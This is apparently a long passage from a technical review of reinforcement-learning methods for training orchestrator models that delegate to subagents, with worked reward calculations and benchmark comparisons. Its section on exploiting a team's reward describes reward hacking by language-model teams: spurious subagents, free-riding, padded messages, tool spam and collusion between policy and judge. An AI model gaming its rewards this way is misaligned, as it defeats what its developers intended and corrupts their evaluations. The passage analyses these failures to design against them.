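Moonshot combines the reward with a limit on how long a rollout may take. A limit on the total number of steps would not encourage delegation, since dividing a job among several agents doesn't reduce the total. Moonshot instead counts critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t [ S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ]

The rollout is divided into stages, numbered t. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that run in parallel. S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Of the subagents in a stage, only the longest-running one counts, because the orchestrator has to wait for it.

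For example, a task might have 12 items that take 8 steps each, plus a final step to write the answer. Starting a group of subagents takes the orchestrator one step.

| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 12 × 8 + 1 = 97 | 97 |
| Four subagents with 24 steps each | 1 + 24 + 1 = 26 | 98 |
| Four subagents with 60, 12, 12 and 12 steps | 1 + 60 + 1 = 62 | 98 |
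| Twelve subagents with 8 steps each | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 | 98 |
| The same twelve plus 88 redundant subagents with 8 steps each | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 | 802 |

The second and third rows have the same number of subagents and the same total, but the uneven split takes more than twice as long. A reward for creating subagents would be the same for both rows, whereas the number of critical steps is higher for the uneven split. Retries can also add many critical steps. If one of the 12 subagents fails and the orchestrator sends out a replacement, the second stage adds 9 critical steps to the original 10.

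The PARL reward doesn't include critical steps. Moonshot limits them in training and evaluation, so they affect learning through the outcome. It hasn't published the limit it used in training. With a limit of 50, for example, a lone orchestrator would have to stop after six of the 12 items, and in the uneven split one subagent would be cut off before it finished. Four equal subagents would finish the task in 26 critical steps and 12 would finish it in 10, but the faster split would gain nothing because both are under the limit. A constraint like this trains the orchestrator to finish within whatever limit the developer sets.

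The last row of the table shows that the measure ignores total computation. Adding 88 redundant subagents makes the total more than eight times as large but leaves the critical steps at 10, the same as if the extra subagents sat idle. Moonshot says that excessive subtasks bring "little benefit" under this metric, which is true, but the metric doesn't penalize them either.

Step counts also measure time only roughly. Running a quick search and loading a slow web page each count as one step, and so does the orchestrator's next action after it receives 100 reports, however long they take to read.

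*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models act as orchestrators, provides some evidence that running many subagents at once and saving time are different skills. It measures parallelism, the average number of subagents running at the same time, separately from how much faster the run was than the same work done serially. K2.5 had the highest parallelism of the models tested, but it didn't save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose parallelism was slightly lower. The paper emphasises avoiding redundant waiting and repeated work. One might expect this result from training that doesn't penalise redundant subagents, but it is weak evidence about PARL because Qwen3.5, from a different developer, also had unusually high parallelism.

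### Tasks that are too long for one agent

The third part of Moonshot's approach is its training tasks. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that a sequential agent would struggle to complete within a fixed budget of reasoning steps and tool calls. Some require wide search, which means exploring many independent sources, as in the company example. Others require deep search, where several lines of reasoning come together only at the end. An example would be identifying a scientist from separate clues about her education, her patents and a prize she won. Moonshot also included tasks based on real workloads, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files.

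The prompts make parallel work more successful without telling the orchestrator to work in parallel, so the outcome reward itself favours delegation. This is probably why the orchestrator keeps delegating after λ1 and λ2 reach zero. In the example with a limit of 50 critical steps, a solo rollout can complete at most half of the items, so a sensible division of the work scores higher even without an auxiliary reward.

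However, such tasks give the orchestrator little practice in deciding not to delegate. Moonshot says that it doesn't assume parallelism helps and that the orchestrator learns whether, when and how to use it. To learn whether to use it, the orchestrator would need many tasks on which working alone scores higher, but Moonshot doesn't report what share of its task mix these make up. Short tasks wouldn't be enough, because the orchestrator could solve many of them with or without delegating, and the rollouts would then score the same.

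Moonshot encourages delegation more openly in its evaluations than its description of the training prompts suggests. In the assign_task tool description, it advises the orchestrator to launch several agents concurrently "whenever possible, to maximize performance". The low step limit on BrowseComp also makes it hard for the orchestrator to do the work alone. Moonshot doesn't say whether the orchestrator saw the same tool description during training. Some of the delegation in those evaluations may therefore come from the instructions and step limits rather than PARL training.

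### Putting a price on computation

Moonshot does limit computation elsewhere in K2.5's training, with a method called Toggle that alternates between two phases. In one, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget, but the budget applies only to tasks on which the model's average accuracy has reached a threshold. In the other, the model can use as many tokens as the general limit allows. Moonshot sets each task's budget from the lengths of correct answers at the start of training. In a test on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle shortened output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance.

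Moonshot does not describe applying this budget to subagents. If it covered only the orchestrator's tokens, the orchestrator could meet it by delegating more work instead of reducing total token use.

Toggle also illustrates a danger of limiting computation too strictly. Moonshot found that models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use extra tokens when they were available, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. An orchestrator trained under a rigid subagent budget might similarly use only a few subagents on a task that needs many.

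ParaManager's reward does include a price for delegated work. It is the sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

R = R_task + R_format + R_diversity + R_efficiency

The first part rewards a correct answer and the second rewards output in the required format. The diversity reward is the average of two yes-or-no scores, one for making at least 1.25 calls per round on average and one for using at least three different tools. The efficiency reward is the average of a score for length and a score for tool cost. Each of these is 1 up to a target and then falls in a straight line to 0 at twice the target:

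score = max(0, 2 − amount / target), when amount > target

The targets are 12,288 tokens and 8 units of tool cost, with subagents counted as tools. A run with a tool cost of 12 units scores 0.5 for cost, and a run at 16 or more scores 0.

This design puts a known ceiling on the reward for parallel work; Moonshot's description of PARL doesn't include one. In a run of 12 rounds, 15 calls are enough to earn the full reward. More calls add nothing to that reward and eventually reduce the efficiency reward, so the model has no incentive to create dozens of pointless subagents.

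The weighting is less convincing, because a wrong run can score as high as a correct one. A correct run that works serially with two tools and stays within budget scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. A wrong run that makes parallel calls to three tools, also within budget, scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Yuan and colleagues don't describe any reduction of the process rewards during training. Moonshot avoids this problem by reducing the auxiliary rewards to zero.

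ParaManager nevertheless performed well. On four sets of mathematics problems, it averaged 82.34% with about 55,100 tokens and 529 seconds per problem. A version restricted to serial calls averaged 76.51% with about 46,800 tokens and 660 seconds, so working in parallel took 20% less time but used about 18% more tokens. During training, the efficiency scores fell sharply at first, as the orchestrator explored more, and later recovered, which suggests that it learned to use fewer calls and less reasoning. The main experiments don't include a version trained without the efficiency reward, so it isn't clear how much of this reduction came from that reward.

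The average of 55,100 tokens is more than twice the length at which the length score reaches zero, so the training budget probably counts only the orchestrator's own transcript and uses units of tool cost to represent the subagents' work. If so, a subagent that reasons at length adds the same number of tool-cost units as one that answers briefly, if both are in the same tool category.

*COLLATOR* (2026) comes closer to penalizing computation itself. Its orchestrator writes a complete specification for a team and earns a reward for task success plus a bonus for low token use. The bonus is based on the workers' tokens, weighted by model capacity, so long runs and unnecessarily capable workers both reduce it. A separate penalty applies to the team's structure, and invalid specifications receive a negative reward. Under a reward like this, the 88 redundant subagents in the earlier table would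 lower the score even though they didn't delay the answer.

A per-step penalty also separates rollouts that an outcome reward would score equally. If two rollouts are both correct but one used 98 steps and the other 802, even a small penalty gives the first a positive advantage and the second a negative one. The penalty must be small enough that a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one. With an illustrative penalty of 0.0005 per step, the two rollouts would score about 0.95 and 0.60, and any wrong answer would score below zero.

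### Ways to exploit a team's reward

Spurious parallelism is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Zhang lists it with four other forms that can occur in teams of language models. He says researchers have reported all five and directly measured at least two, but he doesn't identify those two, and his support varies across the five.

| Form of reward hacking | What happens | Evidence in Zhang's account |
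|---|---|---|
| Spurious parallelism | The orchestrator creates subagents that do no useful work | Moonshot names it and designed r_finish against it |
| Free-riding | An agent contributes little but shares the team's reward | Analogy with "lazy agents" in older multi-agent research, plus methods that target it |
| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge scores them | Observed in debate-style systems |
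| Tool spam | Agents make redundant calls because successful calls earn a reward | Stated as a tendency, with two methods that guard against it |
| Verifier collusion | A policy and a judge from the same model family drift together, and the score loses its meaning | Tests of judges can reveal the drift |

Communication padding is the only one of these problems that Zhang explicitly describes as observed. Moonshot seems to have seen spurious parallelism, since it mentions parallel metrics increasing "dramatically", but it has published no measurements. For the other three, Zhang mostly describes a plausible mechanism and the methods designed to deal with it. Those methods are evidence that researchers take the problems seriously, but not of how often the problems occur.

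Freezing the subagents removes some of these risks, because a subagent that receives no updates cannot learn to free-ride or pad its reports, although it may already write too much. The orchestrator can still learn to exploit its own reward. Because it creates subagents through tool calls, spurious parallelism is in effect a kind of tool spam.

That similarity suggests a remedy, which is for PARL to grant the auxiliary rewards only when the final answer is correct. Zhang reports that MATPO and Agent Lightning similarly reward tool calls only in connection with the result of the whole task. In the worked example, the failed run with trivial subtasks would then drop from 0.40 to 0, but so would the failed run with useful subtasks, and the orchestrator would again learn nothing from groups in which every rollout fails. r_parallel can counter serial collapse because it rewards runs even when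 they fail, which also makes it easy to exploit.

Verifier collusion could affect the outcome reward itself. Moonshot's own swarm benchmark includes writing texts of more than 100,000 words, which have no answer key. If Moonshot trains on similar tasks, it presumably scores them with its generative reward models. Moonshot says it uses several alternative grading rubrics to reduce reward hacking, but different rubrics don't help much if the same model applies them all and has the same blind spots as the orchestrator.

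Zhang also suspects that more elaborate rewards give a model more ways to exploit them. In his collection, methods with many reward terms tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. The methods use different baselines and tests, so he presents this only as a hypothesis. Most of the larger or more practical systems he examined still combine several kinds of reward, as does E³-Orch, which uses three. PARL starts with three reward terms and ends with one, so late in training the main thing left to exploit is the scoring of the final answer.

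## Telling good delegation decisions from bad ones

Because the subagents are frozen, only the orchestrator's decisions need credit, but it makes many of them in a rollout and gets one score for them all. In the company example, it chose how to divide the 12 companies, worded each brief, decided whether to replace a failed search and picked which figures to believe. A score of 30 out of 36 doesn't show which of these decisions earned the 30 points or lost the other six.

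Zhang makes two informal observations about this problem. He uses them to organise his survey and doesn't claim to prove either one.

### Why one score reveals little about one decision

When every decision shares the final reward, a longer run provides less information about each decision. Zhang does not say how quickly this information declines as runs get longer, but a toy example gives a rough idea.

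Suppose a run's score is the number of good decisions in it, and each of its n decisions is good half the time, independently of the rest. Making one decision well adds 1 to the score, while the other n − 1 decisions make the score vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2. Training needs about 4(n − 1) rollouts for the 1-point effect to reach twice its standard error. That is 56 rollouts for 15 decisions, 396 for 100 and about 6,000 for 1,500.

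Delegating to frozen subagents makes it easier to tell good delegation decisions from bad ones, because training only has to assign credit to the orchestrator's own steps. In Moonshot's BrowseComp evaluation, the orchestrator took at most 15 steps. Random variation in the subagents' results still adds noise to the score, so 56 rollouts would be too few in practice.

The value of creating a subagent is the difference between the expected result with it and without it, starting from the same history. A rollout shows the result of only one choice, creating the subagent or not. Comparing rollouts with the subagent to rollouts without it doesn't measure this value, because the two groups usually have different histories.

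For example, suppose the first report on a company looks doubtful in 20% of rollouts. The orchestrator then sends a second subagent 90% of the time, which raises the chance of a correct figure from 30% to 60%. When the first report looks clean, the orchestrator sends a second subagent only 5% of the time, which raises the chance from 90% to 92%. The second subagent helps in both situations, but across all rollouts the figure is correct 66% of the time with a second subagent and 88% of the time without one. This is because the orchestrator mostly sends a second subagent when the first report looks doubtful, and the figure is less likely to be correct in those rollouts anyway.

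A bad starting position distorts policy-gradient training less than it distorts this comparison. Each update raises or lowers the odds of one choice relative to the alternatives at the same point. A bad starting position lowers the scores of all the alternatives, so its effect cancels out on average and only adds noise. This works only if the orchestrator tries the alternatives. Zhang similarly says that the value can be identified if the rollouts cover both choices. Serial collapse is the extreme case in which the rollouts don't cover both.

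A developer can add rewards closer to the decision, as PARL does by rewarding the creation of subagents, or divide the final reward more carefully. Zhang regards these as two ways of doing the same thing, which would explain why seemingly opposite methods can both perform well.

### The same reward for every turn

AgentFlow, one of the two research systems from 2025 that trained only a coordinator, gives every decision in a run the same credit and is designed to make each decision easier to learn from. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its four modules, which all start as the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The planner is the orchestrator. In each turn it sets a sub-goal, chooses a tool and selects the relevant context from a shared memory. The executor runs the tool, and the verifier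 checks whether the result is valid and whether the memory now holds enough to answer the question. If it does, the generator writes the answer; otherwise, another turn begins.

Flow-GRPO trains only the planner. A language model compares the final answer with a reference answer and scores it 1 or 0, and every turn in the rollout receives that score as its reward. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, every turn in a correct rollout, including any useless search, has an advantage of +1.73, and every turn in a wrong one has −0.58.

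What Flow-GRPO changes is the form of the training example. It treats each turn as a separate one, whose input is the question, the tool list and the memory at that point, and whose output is the planner's action. The memory is a short structured record instead of a full transcript, so the planner learns from compact inputs of the kind it will also meet in use. The objective averages over the tokens in a turn and then over the turns in a rollout. A turn therefore carries half of its rollout's weight when there are two turns and a tenth when there are ten. (Under Moonshot's objective, longer rollouts count for more.)

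Li and colleagues trained on search and mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per question, and tested the system on ten benchmarks.

| Type of task | AgentFlow before training | AgentFlow after training |
|---|---|---|
| Search, four benchmarks | 47.2% | 57.3% |
| General assistance (GAIA, text questions only) | 17.2% | 33.1% |
| Mathematics, three benchmarks | 31.7% | 51.5% |
| Science, two benchmarks | 56.5% | 63.5% |

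Another experiment varied the planner while keeping the other modules fixed. On six of the benchmarks, the untrained 7-billion-parameter planner averaged 38.5%. Replacing it with GPT-4o, a far larger model, raised the average by 5.8 points. Fine-tuning the small planner to imitate GPT-4o's runs lowered its average by 19.0 points, while training it with Flow-GRPO raised it by 17.2. The Flow-GRPO planner therefore beat GPT-4o in the same role by 11.4 points.

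Li and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's inability to adapt to the rest of the system. That is plausible, and if true, it would support training an orchestrator around frozen subagents. However, the small planner was also trained on questions similar to those in several of the tests, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with the questions rather than from adapting to the other modules.

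Uniform credit was enough to change specific choices. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google searches fell from 66.2% to 10.9% of the planner's tool calls, while Wikipedia searches rose from 0% to 59.8%.

These experiments don't test uniform credit on long runs. With a limit of ten turns, AgentFlow used an average of 5.42 turns on GAIA and 1.90 on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, so each reward was shared among only a few turns. The planner experiment also compares reinforcement learning with imitation and with no training, but not with any other way of dividing credit among turns. AgentFlow shows that one shared reward can train a planner that makes a handful of decisions in sequence, but doesn't test how well this would work with dozens.

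### Learning who acts next

Narrowing the decision is another way to make credit assignment easier. Puppeteer, the other early research system, trains a central orchestrator to choose which agent acts next as the state of the task changes. When an orchestrator chooses from a fixed set of agents, the same options recur across thousands of rollouts, so training can accumulate evidence about each one. Training provides much less repeated evidence about any particular brief, because the orchestrator may never word it the same way twice.

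However, this choice covers only whom the orchestrator delegates to and in what order, not how it words a brief. In the company example, a brief that omitted the year scored 12 points lower than a precise one, even though the work was divided the same way.

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Puppeteer in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*. Puppeteer-Mono, whose agents all run on the same model, beat other workflows and multi-agent systems using that model on nearly all tasks. Since the agents' underlying ability was the same, the advantage probably comes from how Puppeteer organises them. The standard version, whose agents run on different models, did better still. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models' strengths complement one another. If so, learning which agent to choose should matter more when the agents differ.

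Neither comparison isolates credit assignment. In Zhang's map of the literature, Puppeteer directly addresses rewards and orchestration but bears on credit only indirectly.

*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) uses AgentFlow and Puppeteer as baselines, with the same orchestrator model and training settings for both. AgentFlow scored 0.7 to 4.4 points higher than Puppeteer on all seven benchmarks with each of two sets of executors. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to how they assign credit, but the results give no evidence that learning to choose the next agent is the stronger approach.

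### Branching from a shared history

E³-Orch produces the missing comparison directly by going back to a decision, making it again, and running the rest of the task from there.

Its orchestrator works in rounds. It first writes a milestone, an intermediate objective that someone could check independently, such as "find last year's revenue for all 12 companies". It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks, names an executor for each and lists the dependencies between them. The frozen executors carry out the plan, running independent subtasks in parallel. A summary of their results is added to the history, and the orchestrator either writes another milestone or finishes.

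For each training question, the system first produces two complete runs. It then branches from randomly chosen milestones and plans in each run, keeping the history up to that point, sampling the decision again and running everything after it afresh. Branching at a milestone produces a new objective and a new plan, while branching at a plan changes only how the team pursues the existing objective. Liu and colleagues use two initial runs, four branches per expansion and two rounds of expansion, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 new runs.

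Each decision then has several runs that descend from it, and it receives three rewards.

The performance reward depends on how many of the decision's n descendant runs succeed. Calling that number k, the calculation starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates it with the k successes. It then finds the probability that the resulting success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that failed in all n attempts. The formula is

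R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. For two successes in four runs, this gives 1 − B(3, 8)/B(3, 3) = 1 − (1/360)/(1/30) = 0.92.

| Successful runs | Success rate | Performance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.78 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.98 |
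| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.996 |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.83 |

The formula is meant to account for how much evidence there is. One success in one run earns 0.83, less than two successes in four runs, although its success rate is twice as high. When every run fails, however, the formula gives exactly 0.50 regardless of the number of runs, so a single failure, which could be bad luck, earns the same as 16.

The reward also rises steeply at first and then flattens out. The first success in four adds 0.28, and the fourth adds only 0.02. The reward therefore mostly separates decisions that can work from those that apparently can't, and barely distinguishes fairly reliable decisions from very reliable ones.

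The cost reward compares a decision with its siblings, the alternatives sampled from the same history, by the number of tokens the executors output from that point on. The stronger executor's tokens count double. The reward is the siblings' average count minus the decision's own count, divided by the standard deviation of the siblings' counts. The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan is well formed and the executors can carry it out, and 0 otherwise.

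Liu and colleagues convert each reward into an advantage separately, by subtracting the average for decisions of the same type on that question and dividing by the standard deviation. The final advantage is

A = 1.0 · A_perf + 0.1 · A_cost + 0.1 · A_comp

Suppose the orchestrator samples three plans for the revenue milestone, all of them executable, and these are the only plans on the question.

| Plan | Successful runs | A_perf | Executor tokens | A_cost | Combined advantage |
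|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executor per company | 4 of 4 | +0.88 | 10,000 | −1.22 | +0.76 |
| Three executors with four companies each | 2 of 4 | +0.52 | 6,000 | +1.22 | +0.64 |
| One executor for everything | 0 of 4 | −1.40 | 8,000 | 0 | −1.40 |

If the reward were the plain success rate, the middle plan would have a performance advantage of exactly zero. With this formula, its advantage is clearly positive, because a plan that succeeds half the time scores much closer to one that always succeeds than to one that never does. Its lower cost then brings it almost level with the reliable plan. Whether that is desirable depends on how much the developer minds wrong answers.

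Branching only partly solves the problem Zhang describes. The orchestrator samples its alternatives from its own policy, so if it delegates 99% of the time, four branches will include a run without delegation only 4% of the time. Only the cost reward strictly compares siblings. The performance advantage compares a decision with every decision of the same type on that question, including those with different histories. A mediocre plan that inherits good results from earlier milestones can therefore look better than an excellent plan in a run that started badly.

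### What branching achieved

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator on about 7,000 tasks and tested it on seven benchmarks. They ran every test once with small executors (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and once with GPT-5-mini, which the orchestrator was not trained with. The following results are for the small executors.

| Benchmark | AgentFlow | Puppeteer | Strongest baseline | E³-Orch |
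|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 32.8% | 30.5% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 28.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% | 31.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 65.6% | 61.2% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 57.3% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 16.2% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 20.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6.6% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 7.8% |

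E³-Orch beat the strongest baseline on every benchmark with both kinds of executor, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Its score per thousand executor tokens was also 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best baseline. This measure leaves out the orchestrator's tokens, which favours a system whose orchestrator writes a milestone and a plan in every round.

The consistency of the results is more persuasive than any single margin. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations of less than one point between runs, but the 0.4 they report for AIME24 can't be right. The test has 30 problems, so each run's score is a multiple of 3.3 points. The average of 35.0% lies halfway between two possible scores, so the standard deviation must be at least 1.7 points. The reported figure is probably a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average over 32 runs.

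The baselines also did worse here than in their original setting. Li and colleagues reported 33.1% for trained AgentFlow on GAIA, twice its score in the rerun and well above E³-Orch's 20.5%. The two figures aren't comparable, because Li and colleagues used different tools and only the text questions, but the difference does mean that the ranking holds for one setup.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time. The table shows the average score for each group of benchmarks, with executor tokens per task (in thousands) in brackets.

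| Version | Mathematics | Simulated environments | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 52.3 (6.2) | 66.5 (3.3) | 14.2 (10.4) |
| Independent rollouts instead of branches | 48.8 (7.8) | 62.3 (4.4) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| Plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1 (6.5) | 63.2 (3.3) | 12.5 (10.9) |
| No cost reward | 50.6 (11.3) | 65.1 (5.7) | 13.5 (12.9) |
| Rewards added together before normalising | 50.5 (7.2) | 64.5 (3.5) | 12.9 (10.9) |
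| No milestones, one plan for the whole task | 46.3 (8.5) | 60.7 (6.1) | 10.3 (13.2) |

Replacing the branches with independent rollouts lowered the scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points, which is about E³-Orch's entire lead over AgentFlow. AgentFlow averages 49.6, 61.5 and 11.4 on the same three groups. This is the best evidence among these methods that finer credit assignment improves an orchestrator, because the workflow, the executors and the rewards' purposes stayed the same.

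Milestones mattered even more in two of the three groups. Without them, the orchestrator has to plan the whole task before seeing any results, and training can branch only at that plan. How a developer splits the orchestrator's work into decisions may therefore matter as much as how training assigns credit to them.

Unlike PARL's rewards, the cost reward penalizes the orchestrator for wasted work. Without it, token use rose by between 24% and 82%, while scores fell by no more than 1.7 points. The completeness reward raised the share of plans that the executors could carry out from 60.4% to 95.4%. A plan that can't run produces no result, so without this reward the orchestrator would have learned nothing about performance or cost from about two in five plans.

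### Using the subagents' own feedback

Even a fine-grained score shows the orchestrator only whether a decision was better or worse than others. A subagent that gets stuck often has more specific information, such as which tool it lacked. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) uses this information for training.

In the POrchestra system, a subagent can pause at any point and send the orchestrator a message with its current status, a request and supporting evidence. The orchestrator can then change the subagent's task, context, tools or budget, and the subagent continues with its history intact. In one example, the task was to find the 2020 population of Greenland as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. The orchestrator gave the subagent tools for searching and reading web pages. After 26 tool calls that found only figures for the wrong years, the subagent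 asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator added a tool for running code, along with instructions for querying Wikipedia's revision history, and the subagent's next call returned 56,081.

The training method, On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD), turns such requests into lessons. It has four steps.

1. The orchestrator learns from expert runs by imitation and then produces a set of its own runs.
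2. A frozen copy of the original model reads each delegation or revision, what the subagent did afterwards and the feedback it sent. It judges whether the orchestrator's decision caused the problem. If the user changed the request halfway through, for example, the decision was not at fault and training ignores the feedback. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a hint about how to improve it.
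3. A frozen copy of the orchestrator from the end of step 1 acts as a teacher. It sees the original situation together with the hint, while the orchestrator in training sees only the situation. Training moves the orchestrator's token probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. At the same time, training reinforces the orchestrator's decisions from successful runs.

This is self-distillation, because the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model and differs mainly in having seen the hint. For each token, the quantity to reduce is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

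D = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the orchestrator's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the orchestrator would supply a code tool 10% of the time in a case like the Greenland one, and the teacher, having read the hint, would do so 70% of the time. Treating this as a single yes-or-no choice, D is 0.79. If the orchestrator's probability rises to 50%, D falls to 0.09. Unlike a low score, this signal indicates which choice would have been better.

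OPOD updates only the orchestrator, and the subagents, which run on a separate model, stay frozen.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B as an orchestrator and tested it on GAIA and on GAIA2, where the environment can change while the agents work.

| Training of the POrchestra orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitation | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation and final outcomes | 76.1% | 46.1% |
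| Imitation and hints | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, final outcomes and hints | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Most of the improvement on GAIA2 came from imitation. Adding hints to outcome training raised scores by another 1.8 points on GAIA and 3.1 on GAIA2. The GAIA2 scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would make 3.1 points a difference of four tasks. As one would expect, the gain was concentrated in tasks with changing requirements or time constraints, where success was about eight points higher with hints.

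The gain also depended heavily on the settings. With a different weight on the hints, the GAIA2 score fell as low as 44.5%, and two other ways of measuring the distance to the teacher gave 43.0% and 45.3%. All three results are below the 46.1% that the orchestrator reached without hints. Feng and colleagues made these comparisons on GAIA2 itself, so the 49.2% may be somewhat inflated.

AOrchestra, a rival system in which a subagent's brief stays fixed until it finishes, reached 72.7% on GAIA and 40.0% on GAIA2 after training on imitation and outcomes. With the same kinds of training, POrchestra, which lets subagents interrupt, scored 3.4 and 6.1 points higher than AOrchestra. The complete OPOD system, which also trains on what the subagents send, scored 5.2 and 9.2 points higher than AOrchestra. So about two-thirds of the lead came from letting subagents interrupt, and about a third from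 training on what they sent.

This method will tend to miss mistakes that the subagent doesn't notice. A subagent asks for help when it notices an obstacle. If the brief is vague and the subagent finds two revenue figures and confidently picks the wrong one, it sends an ordinary report, with no request for help that could be turned into a hint about the brief. Because the subagent is frozen, it can't learn to notice more. The orchestrator's own base model judges who was at fault, and it may have the same blind spots as the orchestrator.

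### The price of finer credit

Uniform credit needs no rollouts beyond the group that GRPO already uses, which for AgentFlow was eight per question. E³-Orch's settings allow up to 18 runs per question, but only two are complete, and the other 16 are partial runs, or branches. If a run has six milestones of equal length and the branch points are random, a branch reruns 3.5 milestones on average. The 18 runs are then equivalent to about 11 complete runs.

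Liu and colleagues compared training times on identical hardware with equal group sizes, and E³-Orch took 36.2 hours while AgentFlow took 40.6. They still list the extra computation as a limitation because the number of branches is the product of three settings, so doubling any one setting doubles the number of branches.

Branching also requires the training system to restore the situation at the branch point. Restoring a text history is easy, but restoring the situation is harder if the subagents have edited files or sent messages. Liu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by training with simulated search results and with simulators for the household and shopping tasks.

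OPOD collects one set of runs after the imitation stage and reuses them, so it needs no additional rollouts. It instead requires a judgement on each piece of feedback and the teacher's probabilities at each stored decision. The drawback is that the orchestrator is never trained on the results of its improved policy. If better briefs lead to new kinds of failure, the stored runs won't contain them.

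With large teams of frozen subagents, branching takes far more tokens when the orchestrator is learning how to delegate than when it is learning how to use the reports, because each new delegation means running the subagents again. In the earlier token example, the subagents wrote 60,000 of the 60,900 tokens in a rollout. Testing four other ways to divide the companies would therefore take about 240,000 more tokens, while testing four other ways to combine the finished reports would take fewer than 3,600.

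## Team behaviours that the training changes

As PARL training went on, the orchestrator solved more of its training tasks and ran more subagents in parallel. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, shows both curves, and the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, plots them against training compute. Training clearly changed the orchestrator's behaviour, but it is less clear whether the extra delegation caused the extra accuracy. The PARL reward encouraged both, so both curves could have risen even if delegation contributed nothing. It would be stronger evidence that delegation helped if parallelism kept rising after the auxiliary weights reached zero, when the reward depended only on the outcome. Moonshot hasn't published when the weights reached zero.

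### What the swarm scores compare

Moonshot tested K2.5 as a single agent and as a swarm on three benchmarks, one of them in-house. The WideSearch figures are item F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | not reported | 79.0% |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | not reported | 58.3% |

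The swarm leads the plain single agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but a context limit of 256,000 tokens handicapped the single agent, because Moonshot counted a question as failed if the agent ran past it. The middle column adds a crude remedy called Discard-all, in which the harness deletes the accumulated history once it reaches a set length and the agent continues. This closes 14.3 of the 17.8 points without subagents.

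If the runs are independent, the remaining 3.5 points are about twice the standard error of the difference. Moonshot ran each version once. The swarm is therefore probably slightly more accurate than a single agent with a managed context. It also needed far fewer critical steps than Discard-all.

On WideSearch, Moonshot averaged four runs, which makes the 6.3-point gain less likely to be luck. However, the single agent again had no context management, so some of the gain may come from avoiding context overflow. The 16.7-point gain on the in-house benchmark is best read as an upper estimate, because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work and they include bulk downloading and reading large document collections, which are also in its training mix.

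The speed claim also comes from WideSearch, where Moonshot measured how long each version took to reach a given item F1. The swarm was 3 times as fast as the single agent at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%, which is the source of the "up to 4.5×" in Moonshot's summary. Moonshot describes the swarm's latency as nearly constant across these targets, but in its own figures the swarm's time rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 units, a factor of 2.7. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to just over 7 units, a factor of 3.9.

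On its current help page, Moonshot AI gives the same range, 3 to 4.5 times, for the reduction in critical steps instead of execution time. The two reductions are equal only if every step takes the same amount of time, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise. Running independent searches in parallel should save time even if the orchestrator is untrained.

### Would prompting have been enough?

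Moonshot's swarm differs from its single agent in at least three ways: it has separate contexts, it can do more work, and its orchestrator has learned to delegate. The difference in their scores reflects all three.

The difference in work could be large. On BrowseComp, ten subagents with a limit of 100 steps each could add 1,000 steps of searching to the orchestrator's 15. On WideSearch, the limit was 100 steps for the orchestrator and for each subagent, and on the in-house benchmark it was 100 for the orchestrator and 50 for each subagent. Moonshot doesn't report the total tokens or cost of either version, so readers can't compare them at equal computation. Zhang warns that any system can improve its success rate on such tests with enough computation, whether or not its agents coordinate well.

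The system prompts also differed. Moonshot told the single agent that it faced a very difficult problem and must use its tools. It told the orchestrator to plan the task, work as efficiently as possible and use subagents along with its other tools.

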